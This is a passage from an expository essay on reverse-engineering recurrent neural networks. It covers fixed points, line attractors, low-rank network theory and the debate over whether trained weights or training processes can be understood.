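The last step is to calculate the eigenvalues of J, which are the rates at which displacements grow or shrink along certain directions, the eigenvectors. Here they are +0.5 along the difference between the units and −2.5 along their sum, the same rates that adding and subtracting the equations gave. A network of a thousand units has a thousand eigenvalues, but usually only a few are interesting. A displacement disappears quickly if its eigenvalue is large and negative, and grows if it is positive. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, the displacement persists and can serve as a memory. Some eigenvalues come in pairs with an imaginary part, which gives the speed at which activity rotates.

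This analysis depends on the weights as well as the activity, because J contains them. But it uses only their joint effect at a few chosen states, so nobody has to interpret each weight separately.

### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits, each with its own input and output. An input occasionally delivers a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output must take that value and hold it until the same input delivers the opposite pulse, ignoring pulses on the other two inputs. The network therefore needs eight memory states, one for each combination of three bits.

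Interpreting individual weights would not work here. The connections within the hidden layer began as random numbers, and training changed only the weights to the three outputs. Because those outputs feed back into the hidden layer, training in effect made a rank-three change to a random matrix of up to a million weights.

The search started from 600 states along the network's trajectories and found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Two have four unstable directions each and no obvious function. The other 16 are saddles with a single unstable direction, and activity released on one side of such a saddle settles into a different memory from activity released on the other. The explanation of the two-unit network applies here almost unchanged.

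To test whether the network uses the saddles when it switches memories, Sussillo and Barak chose one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and varied the size of the pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle before returning to the old memory. Above a certain pulse size, the activity moved to the new memory. The explanation correctly predicts these responses to pulses that were not part of the task. The test did not change the saddle itself, which would have required changing the weights.

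Nobody designed this arrangement. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by one bit, so 16 saddles are more than the task needs, and some pairs have more than one saddle between them. According to Sussillo and Barak, networks built by hand to store eight patterns do not have such redundant saddles.

### Keeping a rhythm

Fixed points were likely to explain memory, because a network holding a memory spends most of its time at one. Oscillations are a harder case because the activity never stops changing. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, with a constant input indicating which one.

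Each input value changes the network's equation, so the search for fixed points has to include the input. For each of the 51 values, there is a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the activity traces, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The two unstable eigenvalues are a complex conjugate pair, so activity near the point spirals outwards.

Although the activity stays far from this point during normal operation, the imaginary part of the eigenvalues agrees closely with the required frequency in all 51 cases. An imaginary part of 0.3, for example, corresponds to a wave that repeats about every 21 units of time. Sussillo and Barak also checked why a linear approximation works this far from the point, and found that its linear part was at least twice as large as the first correction to it along all 51 loops. The method can therefore work beyond the immediate surroundings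 of a fixed point, but one has to check how far in each network.

### Ignoring evidence without blocking it

The best-known result of this approach comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same problem. The network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to judge, and had to add up the relevant evidence and ignore the rest.

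In the trained network, both kinds of evidence reach the hidden layer in both contexts, and the dynamics determine which one has a lasting effect. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) recounts that the network has two line attractors, which are rows of fixed points at any of which activity can rest. One exists only in the motion context and the other only in the colour context. The activity's position along the line stores the evidence so far.

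A pulse of evidence pushes the activity off the line. The activity then returns, but not necessarily to where it started. If u is the push and r is the direction of the line, the lasting change is

change = (s · u) r

where s is a list of numbers called the selection vector. (In the terms of linear algebra, r and s are the right and left eigenvectors for the direction in which activity persists.) Suppose that motion evidence pushes along (1, 0), colour evidence pushes along (0, 1), and the line runs along (1, 1). In the motion context s is (1, 0), so a motion pulse of 0.2 leaves the activity at (0.2, 0.2), while a colour pulse of 0.2 fades completely. In the colour context s is (0, 1), and the roles are reversed.

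Smith and colleagues trained their own 128-unit network on the task and found that in each context the selection vector s lines up with the relevant input and is nearly at right angles to the other. The network preserves evidence along one direction, and displacements in all other directions decay quickly. This explanation is short and helps prevent an easy mistake about gates, although calculating s requires the weights.

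### Counting good and bad words

The tasks so far are artificial. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead analysed networks that process real reviews word by word and classify them as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what it stores, trained on Yelp reviews.

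Two or three directions in state space account for about 90% of the variation in the network's activity, even though plots of its individual units over time look like noise. Before training, it takes far more directions to account for that much. A search for fixed points found about 500 approximate ones, arranged along a curve that lines up with the weights to the output. Words such as "amazing" push the activity towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The activity's position along the curve is therefore a running total of the positive and negative words the network has read so far.

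The eigenvalues show how long the total lasts. This network moves in steps, one per word, so an eigenvalue λ is the factor by which a displacement changes at each step. The displacement fades with a time constant of

τ = 1 / |ln λ|

words. At the fixed points the slowest direction has a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, which corresponds to a λ of 0.999. The next two last for roughly 100 words. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of one, the slowest direction still holds about 84% of the effect of the first word, against about 17% for a direction with a time constant of 100.

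Nearly all combinations of architecture and data gave the same result, which is relevant to whether different networks find the same solution. But the linear approximation predicts the next state with an error of about 10% when it starts from the true state at every word. When it runs by itself, it drifts away from the network and classifies reviews much less accurately.

The other gap is word order, since a running total treats "not bad" as two negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their networks with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a score and ignores order. On Yelp reviews, this model is right 93.4% of the time, while the three gated architectures reach 95% to 96%. On IMDB film reviews, it is right 88.5% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the best of the four networks. The line attractor therefore explains the performance that a far simpler model already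 achieves, but not what the recurrent networks add on Yelp. In 2020, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how words such as "not" change the effect of the words that follow. Adding these effects to the bag-of-words model recovered over 90% of the difference in performance between it and the recurrent network.

Fixed points do not always match the task so closely. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, analysed networks that classify users' requests. Trajectories end in outer regions of state space that align with the output weights for each kind of request. The number and kinds of fixed points, though, depend on the network's settings and the type of recurrent unit. In these networks, the regions where trajectories end seem to explain more than the fixed points do.

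### Slow points and switching linear systems

A network can do a memory task without fixed points at the states that store the memory. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which requires holding two values in memory. The trained network has only two fixed points. It holds the values on a sheet of slow points, whereas an engineer might build a plane of fixed points, with one direction for each value. Activity on the sheet drifts so little that it hardly matters during a 30-second trial, but the drift is clear in simulations of 1,000 seconds.

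Slow points also allow a linear approximation, provided that the linear term is larger than both the remaining drift and the second-order term. To test this approximation, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with linear systems built around 2,000 slow points, always using the system for the point nearest the current state. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store its value and move the previous value to second place. The linear systems stored the new value well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but the error for moving the previous value was about eleven times as large, at 0.074.

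They also added random noise to the weights within the hidden layer. The sheet of slow points became less even and the remembered values drifted more, but the sheet stayed in about the same place and the network still worked tolerably well. This favours the dynamical view, because the dynamical explanation still held after a change that would have invalidated any account based on exact weights.

Choosing the nearest slow point is only a rule of thumb, and errors build up when the approximation runs for long. Smith and colleagues proposed to solve both problems during training. Alongside the recurrent network they train a second network that takes the current state and proposes a fixed or slow point, e, for the approximation. The linear system then takes one step around that point:

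next state − e = J(e) (present state − e) + effect of the input

Training penalises any gap between this system and the recurrent network, and any movement of the recurrent network at e. This produces a switching linear system that can run through an entire trial. On the three-bit memory task and the context task, it followed its network more closely over whole trials than the older method did, even though the older method was restarted from the true state at every step.

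A drawback of the method is that it can change the network it is meant to explain. On the three-bit task, Smith and colleagues found that joint training produced a different set of fixed points from ordinary training, even when it started from the weights of an ordinarily trained network. On the context task, joint training hardly changed the solution. Sparse transformers and bilinear layers have a similar drawback. The method is still useful when it fails, because a network that the switching system cannot match probably does not work by switching between linear regimes.

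### Networks driven by noise

A map of fixed points assumes that the input is constant, or absent between brief pulses. If the input changes all the time, so does the map. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied this case in recurrent networks whose only input was random noise. They trained the networks to produce symbols with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing each symbol.

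Without input, the activity always settles at the same fixed point, rather than at a different attractor for each hidden state, as one would expect after the three-bit memory. The usual analysis therefore explains little. With noise, the activity moves around a loop, or several connected loops for more complicated models. It lingers in slow regions, each with its own output probabilities, and crosses quickly between them.

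Torre and colleagues divided the state space by the average number of steps before the most likely symbol changes. They call a region a cluster if this number is above eight and a transition if it is below two. The regions in between are "kick-zones", where the activity begins to leave a cluster. They then restarted the network many times from the same state with different noise. Trajectories that started in a cluster spread apart, and only some left it. Trajectories that started in a transition stayed together and went on to the next cluster. The noise therefore determines when the network leaves a cluster, but has little effect on its path to the next one.

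Torre and colleagues examined single units and weights to find out what starts a crossing. In a network of 150 units that imitates a model with two hidden states, they found two groups of three "kick neurons", one for each direction, that become active just as the activity leaves a cluster. The units in a group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons. When the kick neurons were silenced, the network's activity stayed trapped in its cluster, and when their activity was doubled, the network overshot the next cluster. Removing the noise from the population that drives them had the same effect as silencing them, while changing other units left the switching intact.

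The trajectories showed what needed explaining, but the cause was in the units and weights. This supports a complaint by Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, that a map of state space does not reveal what each unit does. They trained networks of 12 recurrent units to report properties of a moving block, for example its size, brightness and direction. They then used a measure of shared information to find the units that carry each property. Setting those units to zero damaged reports of that property more than reports of the others. Anyone who wants to repair or alter a network needs to know what its units do, even if strict Hopfieldians could call this second-level detail.

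### Finite automata and the observer

The most basic objection is to reducing a continuous state space to a short list of states. In 1992 Lee Giles and colleagues trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones. They divided the state space into boxes and recorded which box each symbol led to. This gives a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Some of the extracted automata classified new strings better than the networks they came from, which is useful but means that they do not describe those networks exactly.

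John Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the automaton may depend more on how the boxes are drawn than on the network. Suppose a network's activity circles a loop, advancing 120 degrees between regular recordings. Dividing the loop into three equal arcs gives a machine that steps through three states in a fixed order, while dividing it into halves gives a machine with two states, one of which is sometimes followed by itself and sometimes by the other, apparently at random. If the activity instead advances by an angle that never brings it back to the same point, no division into a finite number of arcs gives every arc a definite successor, and finer divisions only produce larger machines. Kolen pointed to a similar problem in networks that amplify small differences, where two states in the same box can lead to quite different later activity.

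The best reply is to divide the state space according to the dynamics. In the three-bit memory, each attractor has a region from which activity flows to it, and those regions are the same for every observer. Michael Casey showed in 1996 that if a network reliably carries out the computation of a finite automaton despite some noise, the organisation of its state space must mirror the smallest automaton that can perform that computation.

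Casey's result answers Kolen for networks with robust, discrete memories, but not for the networks of Torre and colleagues, which have only one attractor. The tests with noise and silenced units show that clusters and transitions behave differently. But the researchers chose the borders at two and eight steps, and other cut-offs would have put some states in different zones.

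## The case that only the training process can be understood

Explaining a trained network by its connections or by its dynamics assumes that the network has a description short enough for a person to follow. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this for any network that performs a complicated task. They suggest asking how a network learns its task instead of how it works once trained. Their advice is for neuroscientists, but their argument starts from artificial networks.

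The code that defines and trains an image classifier takes up fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it. It specifies an architecture (which units exist and how they are linked), an objective (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and a learning rule (how each weight changes in response to error). Running the code produces millions of weights that nobody can follow. The argument built on this contrast has four steps:

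1. People can understand a system only if it has a compact description.
2. A network that performs a complex task well must store a great many facts about the world, and these facts cannot be compressed.
3. Its weights and representations therefore have no compact description that still performs the task, so people cannot understand them.
4. The architecture, objective and learning rule do have a compact description, so people can understand those.

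This summary overstates how certain Lillicrap and Kording are. They say that compactness has been necessary "at least so far", and allow that someone may eventually understand an image classifier or prove that nobody can.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, a player who follows three rules can never be beaten. Nobody has a comparable list for Go. People have long tried to explain good play in books, but any short list of rules leaves out a lot that would improve play.

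Knowledge of the world has the same problem. No general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. A system that knows these facts must have stored each one, and people know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Attempts to shrink trained networks also support this view. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that classifiers of ordinary photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed versions were not understandable either.

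But Go and balloons are different cases. The number of possible games is a poor guide to how long a good strategy must be. In Nim, where players take objects from heaps, the number of possible games has no limit, yet one rule of arithmetic finds a winning move whenever there is one. Go also involves no facts about the world beyond its rules, which fit on a page. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play at a superhuman level from those rules and games against itself. Its weights therefore have a short description in principle, made up of the rules, the training code and the random numbers it started from. People still don't understand AlphaGo Zero, because Go lacks a description that is both short and quick enough for a person to use.

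### The analogy with a gas

Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but its temperature and pressure predict much of what it will do. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description for brains. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms are identical, interchangeable and quick to lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. They also argue that no compact description can perform a task whose environment has no compact description. A rough model of something simpler, such as eye movements, could still be useful.

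Some simple laws do hold for trained networks, however. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. One is neural collapse, in which a classifier's last hidden layer, by the end of training, gives nearly the same activity for every example of a category, and the averages for the different categories are equally far apart. With three categories, the averages form an equilateral triangle. So units with different histories can still obey a simple law as a group. But the law is the same for cats and dogs as for cars and ships, and it does not explain how the network recognises any of them, so the second reply still holds.

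### What an explanation may leave out

Lillicrap and Kording say they would change their minds if there were an intermediate language in which someone could write a powerful network without training it. The hand-built curve detectors meet this condition for one part of one network, but no whole image classifier comes close to meeting it. Simon and colleagues invite readers to try writing a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is so hard.

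The condition is reasonable for a claim to understand a whole network, but explaining one behaviour requires less. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that models are always partial, so researchers should specify what they want to explain, how much of it must be intelligible, and to whom. The circuit that closes quotation marks in a sparse transformer compactly explains that behaviour, even though most of the model remains unexplained.

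Treating understanding as compression does not rule this out. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, in which a person understands something better if they can generate more information about it while memorising less. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and a short explanation of one behaviour adds to it even if it explains little else.

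A harder question is whether stored facts can be separated from the procedures that use them. In the networks that classify reviews, the procedure is to keep a running total of positive and negative words, and the facts are a long list of how positive or negative each word is. Someone can understand the procedure without learning the list, just as people can understand how a dictionary works without knowing every word in it. Induction heads depend even less on stored facts, because they also work on random tokens.

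Stored facts and procedures are not always so easy to separate. Nobody could predict that the attention head would mistakenly favour "keep in bay" unless they knew which phrases it stores. In an image classifier, it is not even obvious what counts as a fact, because a unit that detects dog heads both stores information about dogs and carries out a step in recognising them.

Lillicrap and Kording also rely on a similar separation. Their account of training is compact only because it leaves out the training data, which *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls "undeniably non-compact". Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and propose to divide the account into compact principles and data that nobody can grasp. But if an account of training can leave out the data, an account of the trained network should be able to leave out the facts it has stored. The two cases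 still differ in practice, because engineers keep the code and the data in separate files, whereas training mixes procedures and facts in the same weights.

### How well people understand training

Lillicrap and Kording argue that knowing the training recipe is useful because people can vary it and apply it to new tasks, while a set of weights is of little use beyond the task it was trained for. This is true, but people can use a recipe without knowing what it will produce. Gao and Ganguli pointed out in 2015 that researchers know a network's learning rule and every example it was trained on, yet still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works. Simon and colleagues add that engineers found today's training methods largely by trial and error.

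Even the simplest learning rule, gradient descent, has surprised people. It fits on one line:

new weight = old weight − η × slope of the error

where η is the step size. Suppose that the error is shaped like a bowl with curvature c. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but gets closer each time. With c = 25 the factor is −1.5, and the weight moves further away. The boundary is at c = 2/η, which is 20 here.

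In the experiments that Simon and colleagues describe, the greatest curvature rises to about 2/η and stays there, so training neither remains safely below this boundary nor diverges. Theorists have a good account of why the curvature stops rising, but not yet a quantitative one of why it rises in realistic networks. The fourth step of the argument is therefore only half right, because people understand the instructions but are still working out what happens when a computer follows them.

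### Solving the course of learning

The emphasis on training goes back to at least 2016, when Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that brains also optimise objectives, which differ between regions and change as the brain develops. Colaço and colleagues mention a 2019 paper by Richards and colleagues as another attempt to understand networks through what is compressible about them.

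Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, are sympathetic to this view but object to a strong version of it, in which researchers choose the architecture, objective and learning rule and regard any theory of the resulting computation as a just-so story. They ask how anyone can form testable hypotheses about the computation if it emerges from blind optimisation. They recommend simplifying networks until the mathematics of learning can be solved.

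Their main example is the deep linear network, which has hidden layers but no squashing function. It can only learn what a network without hidden layers could learn, but it learns it differently. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes how theorists break up the tangled equations for all the weights into separate equations with one variable each. Each equation follows one pattern in the data. Let s be the strength of the pattern and a the amount the network has learned so far. With suitably scaled inputs, a network without a hidden layer follows

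da/dt = s − a

With one hidden layer, a is the product of two weights. If these are equal, it follows

da/dt = 2a (s − a)

The extra factor of a makes learning slow at first, because a weight can have little effect while the other is close to zero. Starting from a₀, the network has learned half of the pattern at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

A strong pattern, such as the difference between animals and plants, might have s = 3, and a weaker one, such as the difference between roses and daisies, might have s = 1. If both start at a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of the first at t ≈ 1.3 and half of the second at t ≈ 3.5. It learns 90% of the first before it reaches 10% of the second. A network without a hidden layer, starting from zero, would have learned half of both at t ≈ 0.7.

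Saxe and colleagues use this result to explain why children learn broad categories before finer ones, and in stages. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that their language model also learned some things before others, with parts of speech coming earlier than topics. But they only observed this order, while the equations for linear networks predict the order in which those networks learn.

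### Why the months form a circle

Some recent work goes further and derives structure inside trained networks. In several language models, the activity for the twelve months lies on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often the names of months occur near each other in text. That frequency depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart the months are.

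They work out the consequences for word embedding models, which learn a list of coordinates for each word purely from such co-occurrences. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a table M, whose entries are high for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The four seasons are enough to see why this gives a circle. Suppose that the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.25 for opposite ones:

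M = [1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5; 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.5, 1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1]

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't distinguish the seasons. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with an eigenvalue of 0.75. They put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), apart from a common scale. These points lie on a circle in seasonal order. Other tables with the same symmetry have the same eigenvectors, and the numbers in the table only affect how much each eigenvector matters.

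The curves that Karkada and colleagues derive for months and for historical years closely match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activity of a large language model. To test their explanation, they removed every sentence that mentions two months from the data, and the circle still appeared in embeddings of moderate length. They argue that the remaining text still contains the pattern because many other words vary with the time of year.

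This is a compact account of something inside a large network, the kind of account Lillicrap and Kording thought unlikely to be available. It is also an account of training, but it relies mostly on the data, which they regard as impossible to communicate. A person can understand one regularity in Wikipedia without taking in the whole encyclopedia. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) takes a similar approach, deriving concepts from the main patterns in the statistics of the training text.

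The evidence for large language models is that their representations match a theory worked out for simpler models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that this kind of research usually derives representations in simple models and explains their static arrangement. Arranging the months in a circle may help a model work out which month comes five months after November, but the existence of the circle does not show how the model gets the answer.

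### Why this output?

Accounts of training are good at explaining why a network has a certain structure and what it would have learned from different data, but understanding the trained network also requires knowing how that structure works. Simon and colleagues hope that their theory will do for trained networks what evolution does for biology. They admit that it will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own, and want it to be used alongside research on circuits and features.

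Some methods trace an output back to the training examples that contributed most to it. They can explain where a mistaken belief about balloons came from, but they do not by themselves identify the weights or activity that produced the mistake when someone asked the question. A person needs that information to predict the effect of changing those weights or that activity.

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case because it was trained without a dataset, so a description of its training has none to leave out. Anyone can learn the rules of Go and read how the network was trained. But from that alone, they can explain a surprising move only as they would any other, by saying that training for wins produced a network that prefers it. To find out what about the position led to the move, they have to look at the trained network.

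## Deriving the dynamics from the weights

Deriving a map of state space from the weights of the two-unit network took a few lines of algebra. Some researchers think that if the same derivation were possible in large networks, there would be no need to choose between connections and dynamics, because the weights would explain the dynamics and the dynamics would explain the behaviour.

Neuroscientists have raised the same possibility. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (CCN, 2023), by the organisers of a conference workshop, asks whether the two views can merge, whether the Hopfieldian view should absorb the Sherringtonian one, or whether both should remain as complementary perspectives. The organisers hope for models that translate between the two views.

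Low-rank recurrent networks are the best-developed models of this kind. Researchers usually record a network's activity first and then discover that it varies in only a few ways. The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) points out that in a low-rank network, the weights specify how the activity comes to be limited in this way.

### A thousand units and one variable

Take a network of N hidden units in which every weight, including each unit's weight to itself, is 1.5/N. With a thousand units, it has a million weights of 0.0015 each. Without input, the equation for unit i is

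dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + (1.5/N) [tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) + … + tanh(x_N)]

The sum in brackets is the same for every unit. Subtracting the equation for unit j from the equation for unit i therefore leaves only the leak:

d(xᵢ − xⱼ)/dt = −(xᵢ − xⱼ)

After five units of time, less than 1% of any difference between two units remains. Once all the units have practically the same activation, k, the sum in brackets is N tanh(k), and a single equation replaces the original thousand:

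dk/dt = −k + 1.5 tanh(k)

The activity moves away from the fixed point at k = 0 and towards one of two attractors, at about 1.29 and −1.29, so the network can store one bit. In the two-unit network, the activity follows the same equation along the line a = −b, although the weights there are negative. Units that inhibit each other settle at opposite values, whereas units that excite each other settle at the same value.

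The equation for k also predicts how damage affects the network. Cutting one connection lowers the input to one unit by only a thousandth, so the memory survives. Silencing units reduces the coefficient of 1.5 in proportion to their number. Since the memory needs a coefficient above 1, it disappears once a third of the units are silent.

### Two patterns and their overlap

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out the theory for less uniform networks. A weight matrix of rank one consists of two lists of numbers, m and n, with one entry per unit:

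weight from unit j to unit i = mᵢ nⱼ / N

The list n determines how much each sender counts towards a total, and m determines how the network distributes that total among the receivers. Whatever state the network is in, its recurrent connections can only push the activity along the direction m. Without input, the activity therefore settles into the pattern m multiplied by some number k, which follows

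dk/dt = −k + (1/N) [n₁ tanh(m₁k) + … + n_N tanh(m_N k)]

In the example above, every entry of m is 1 and every entry of n is 1.5. When k is small, tanh(mk) is nearly equal to mk, and k grows at a rate of −1 plus the overlap between the two lists:

overlap = (m₁n₁ + m₂n₂ + … + m_N n_N) / N

An overlap above 1 makes the state at zero unstable and gives the network two stable states. This condition on the weights also describes the flow. Any mixture of positive and negative weights with a large enough overlap satisfies it, so we cannot tell from any single weight whether such a network has a memory.

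Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic add a matrix of random weights to the structured one. With the random matrix alone, activity dies away if the matrix's strength, g, is below 1 and fluctuates chaotically if g is above 1. Combined with the structured matrix, the random one scatters the units around the pattern m and weakens the memory. If the random matrix is much stronger than the structured one, only unstructured chaos remains. If their strengths are comparable, the network can still hold one of two states on average while its units fluctuate chaotically.

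The theory assumes that the network is large and that the structured weights are weak and independent of the random ones. Training can violate the independence assumption. In the network with three bits of memory, for instance, training fitted the rank-three change to one particular random matrix.

### Writing the weights for a task

The derivation also works in the other direction, from a task to the weights. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed a rank-one network that responds to stimulus A but not to stimulus B. Each stimulus is a random pattern of input to the hidden units, and an output unit reads their activity through random weights. They set n equal to the pattern of stimulus A and m equal to the output weights. When stimulus A is presented, the recurrent connections push the activity along m, which produces a response in the output unit. Stimulus B has almost no overlap with n, so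 it produces almost no output.

Most hidden units in this network respond to both stimuli, so looking at them one at a time would be confusing. But the design is easy to understand and required no training. Lillicrap and Kording said they would change their minds if people could write powerful networks in this way. This network only tells two random patterns apart, so it is far from powerful, but it shows that people can write a network with mixed, distributed activity.

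With rank two, the same method gives a network that bases its output on one kind of evidence and ignores another. Each kind has its own pair of lists. The context cue raises the threshold that the irrelevant evidence must cross to affect the output.

In general, a network of rank R has R variables like k. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) shows that such a network can approximate any dynamics in R dimensions if its units form enough populations, which are groups of units whose entries in the lists follow the same statistics. According to *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, the number of populations limits what the network can compute with its R variables.

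Populations matter because the slope of tanh falls from 1 at an activation of 0 to 0.07 at an activation of 2. Suppose one population passes on motion evidence and another colour evidence. A context cue that pushes the colour units from 0 to 2 reduces the effect of a small change in colour to about a fourteenth of its size. Alexis Dubreuil and colleagues reported in 2022 that low-rank networks trained to switch between two kinds of evidence rely on two populations and on slope changes like this one.

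### Finding the part of the weights that matters

Ordinary training doesn't produce low-rank weight matrices. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether the theory is relevant to ordinary networks. They trained 20 networks to integrate evidence according to context and 20 to produce sine waves, each with 100 units and no constraint on its weights. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in activity, but the weight matrices remained high-dimensional throughout training.

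The usual way to simplify a matrix is to split it into rank-one parts, order these by size and keep the largest. This barely simplified the trained networks. In one example network for each task, Krause and colleagues had to keep 88 of the 100 parts for integration and 86 for sine waves to restore performance, even though they allowed up to four times the full network's error.

Adding more parts sometimes made things worse. With 60 parts, the integration network gave the right answer to two opposite stimuli in the same context. Adding the 61st made it give the same answer to both. Krause and colleagues traced this failure to a slight change in the flow near the start of the trial. A small push there determines which way a trajectory goes, so a part's size is a poor guide to its importance.

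So they looked for the directions that most affect the flow. Let a be a direction in state space, written as a list of numbers with length 1. The matrix

Ŵ = W − a (aᵀW)

is the original weight matrix without its ability to push activity along a. Starting from the same state, the network takes one small step with W and one with Ŵ, and the distance between the two results measures the importance of a:

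Δf = |next state with W − next state with Ŵ|

The direction that makes Δf largest is the first operative dimension at that state. Krause and colleagues repeated the calculation at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories, weighted each direction by its Δf, and combined the results into one ranked list.

The two next states differ by a (aᵀW tanh(x)) times the step size, so Δf is largest when a points along W tanh(x), the push that the recurrent connections give the activity at x. These operative dimensions are thus the main directions in which the weights push the activity in the states the network visits.

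The two-unit network shows why this differs from ranking by size. The parts of its weight matrix that act on the difference and on the sum are equal in size, so size gives no basis for choosing between them. While the network holds its bit, both the activity and the push lie along the difference, so keeping only that direction preserves the memory.

On average over the 20 networks for each task, 15 operative dimensions were enough for integration and 29 for sine waves. These are column dimensions, the directions in which the weights push the activity. For row dimensions, which describe the activity that the weights respond to, the numbers are 27 and 41. The simplified networks gave similar outputs to the originals and also followed their trajectories. Much of the trained weight matrix therefore contributes almost nothing to the task.

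Dimensions found in one context worked poorly in the other, but dimensions found for one choice worked fairly well for the other. This also fits the finding that each context has its own line attractor, which both choices share.

### The states that nobody sampled

Operative dimensions are defined using the states that the network visits, so they cannot be found from the weights alone. When Krause and colleagues used random states instead, the same number of dimensions gave much worse performance. Using too few states along the trajectories also gave worse results. They acknowledge that their choice of states is somewhat arbitrary, and that the method is designed to reproduce the dynamics only at those states.

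Some networks behave very differently away from their trained trajectories, so sampling only those trajectories can miss chaos elsewhere. In *Complexity without chaos*, Laje and Buonomano (2012) trained chaotic networks of 800 units, each to repeat the trajectory that followed a particular input pulse. Before training, a small gap between two trajectories grew more than a thousandfold per second. After training, trajectories following the trained pulse stayed together for the two seconds covered by training, but small gaps between trajectories following a different pulse still grew about twentyfold per second on average.

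This weakens the argument that weights cover untried inputs, because a weight matrix simplified using recorded activity may not cover them, even though the full matrix does.

### Fitting a simpler network

Another approach is to replace the trained network with a low-rank one that behaves the same way. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) train a low-rank network to reproduce the activity of every unit in the original. They can then apply low-rank theory to the replacement's weights.

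For context-dependent decisions, a rank-one replacement matrix reproduced the activity accurately. Keeping only the largest components of the original matrix required rank four or five for the same accuracy, and a much higher rank with other training settings. A second task, deciding whether two stimuli separated by a delay match, required a rank-two replacement.

A replacement may produce the right activity by a different mechanism, so Valente and colleagues tested whether the mechanism carried over. They grouped the units of the rank-one replacement by their weights and found two populations, each needed in only one context. Each unit of the replacement corresponds to one unit of the original network, so they could silence the same units in the original. Its performance then fell in the predicted context but not in the other. These populations were not apparent in the original network's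 weights.

This is strong evidence that the two networks share a mechanism, but it doesn't mean that they share their weights. Valente and colleagues also tested their method on low-rank networks whose weights they already knew. Across four tasks, the correlation between the recovered and true weights was only 0.39 to 0.57. When they removed the parts of the weights that, according to the theory, don't affect the activity, the correlation rose to at least 0.93 for three of the tasks, but only to 0.63 for the fourth. Many different weight matrices can produce the same activity, which is also why *JEDI* (2026), a newer method for fitting networks to brain recordings, restricts their rank.

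### A small circuit inside a larger network

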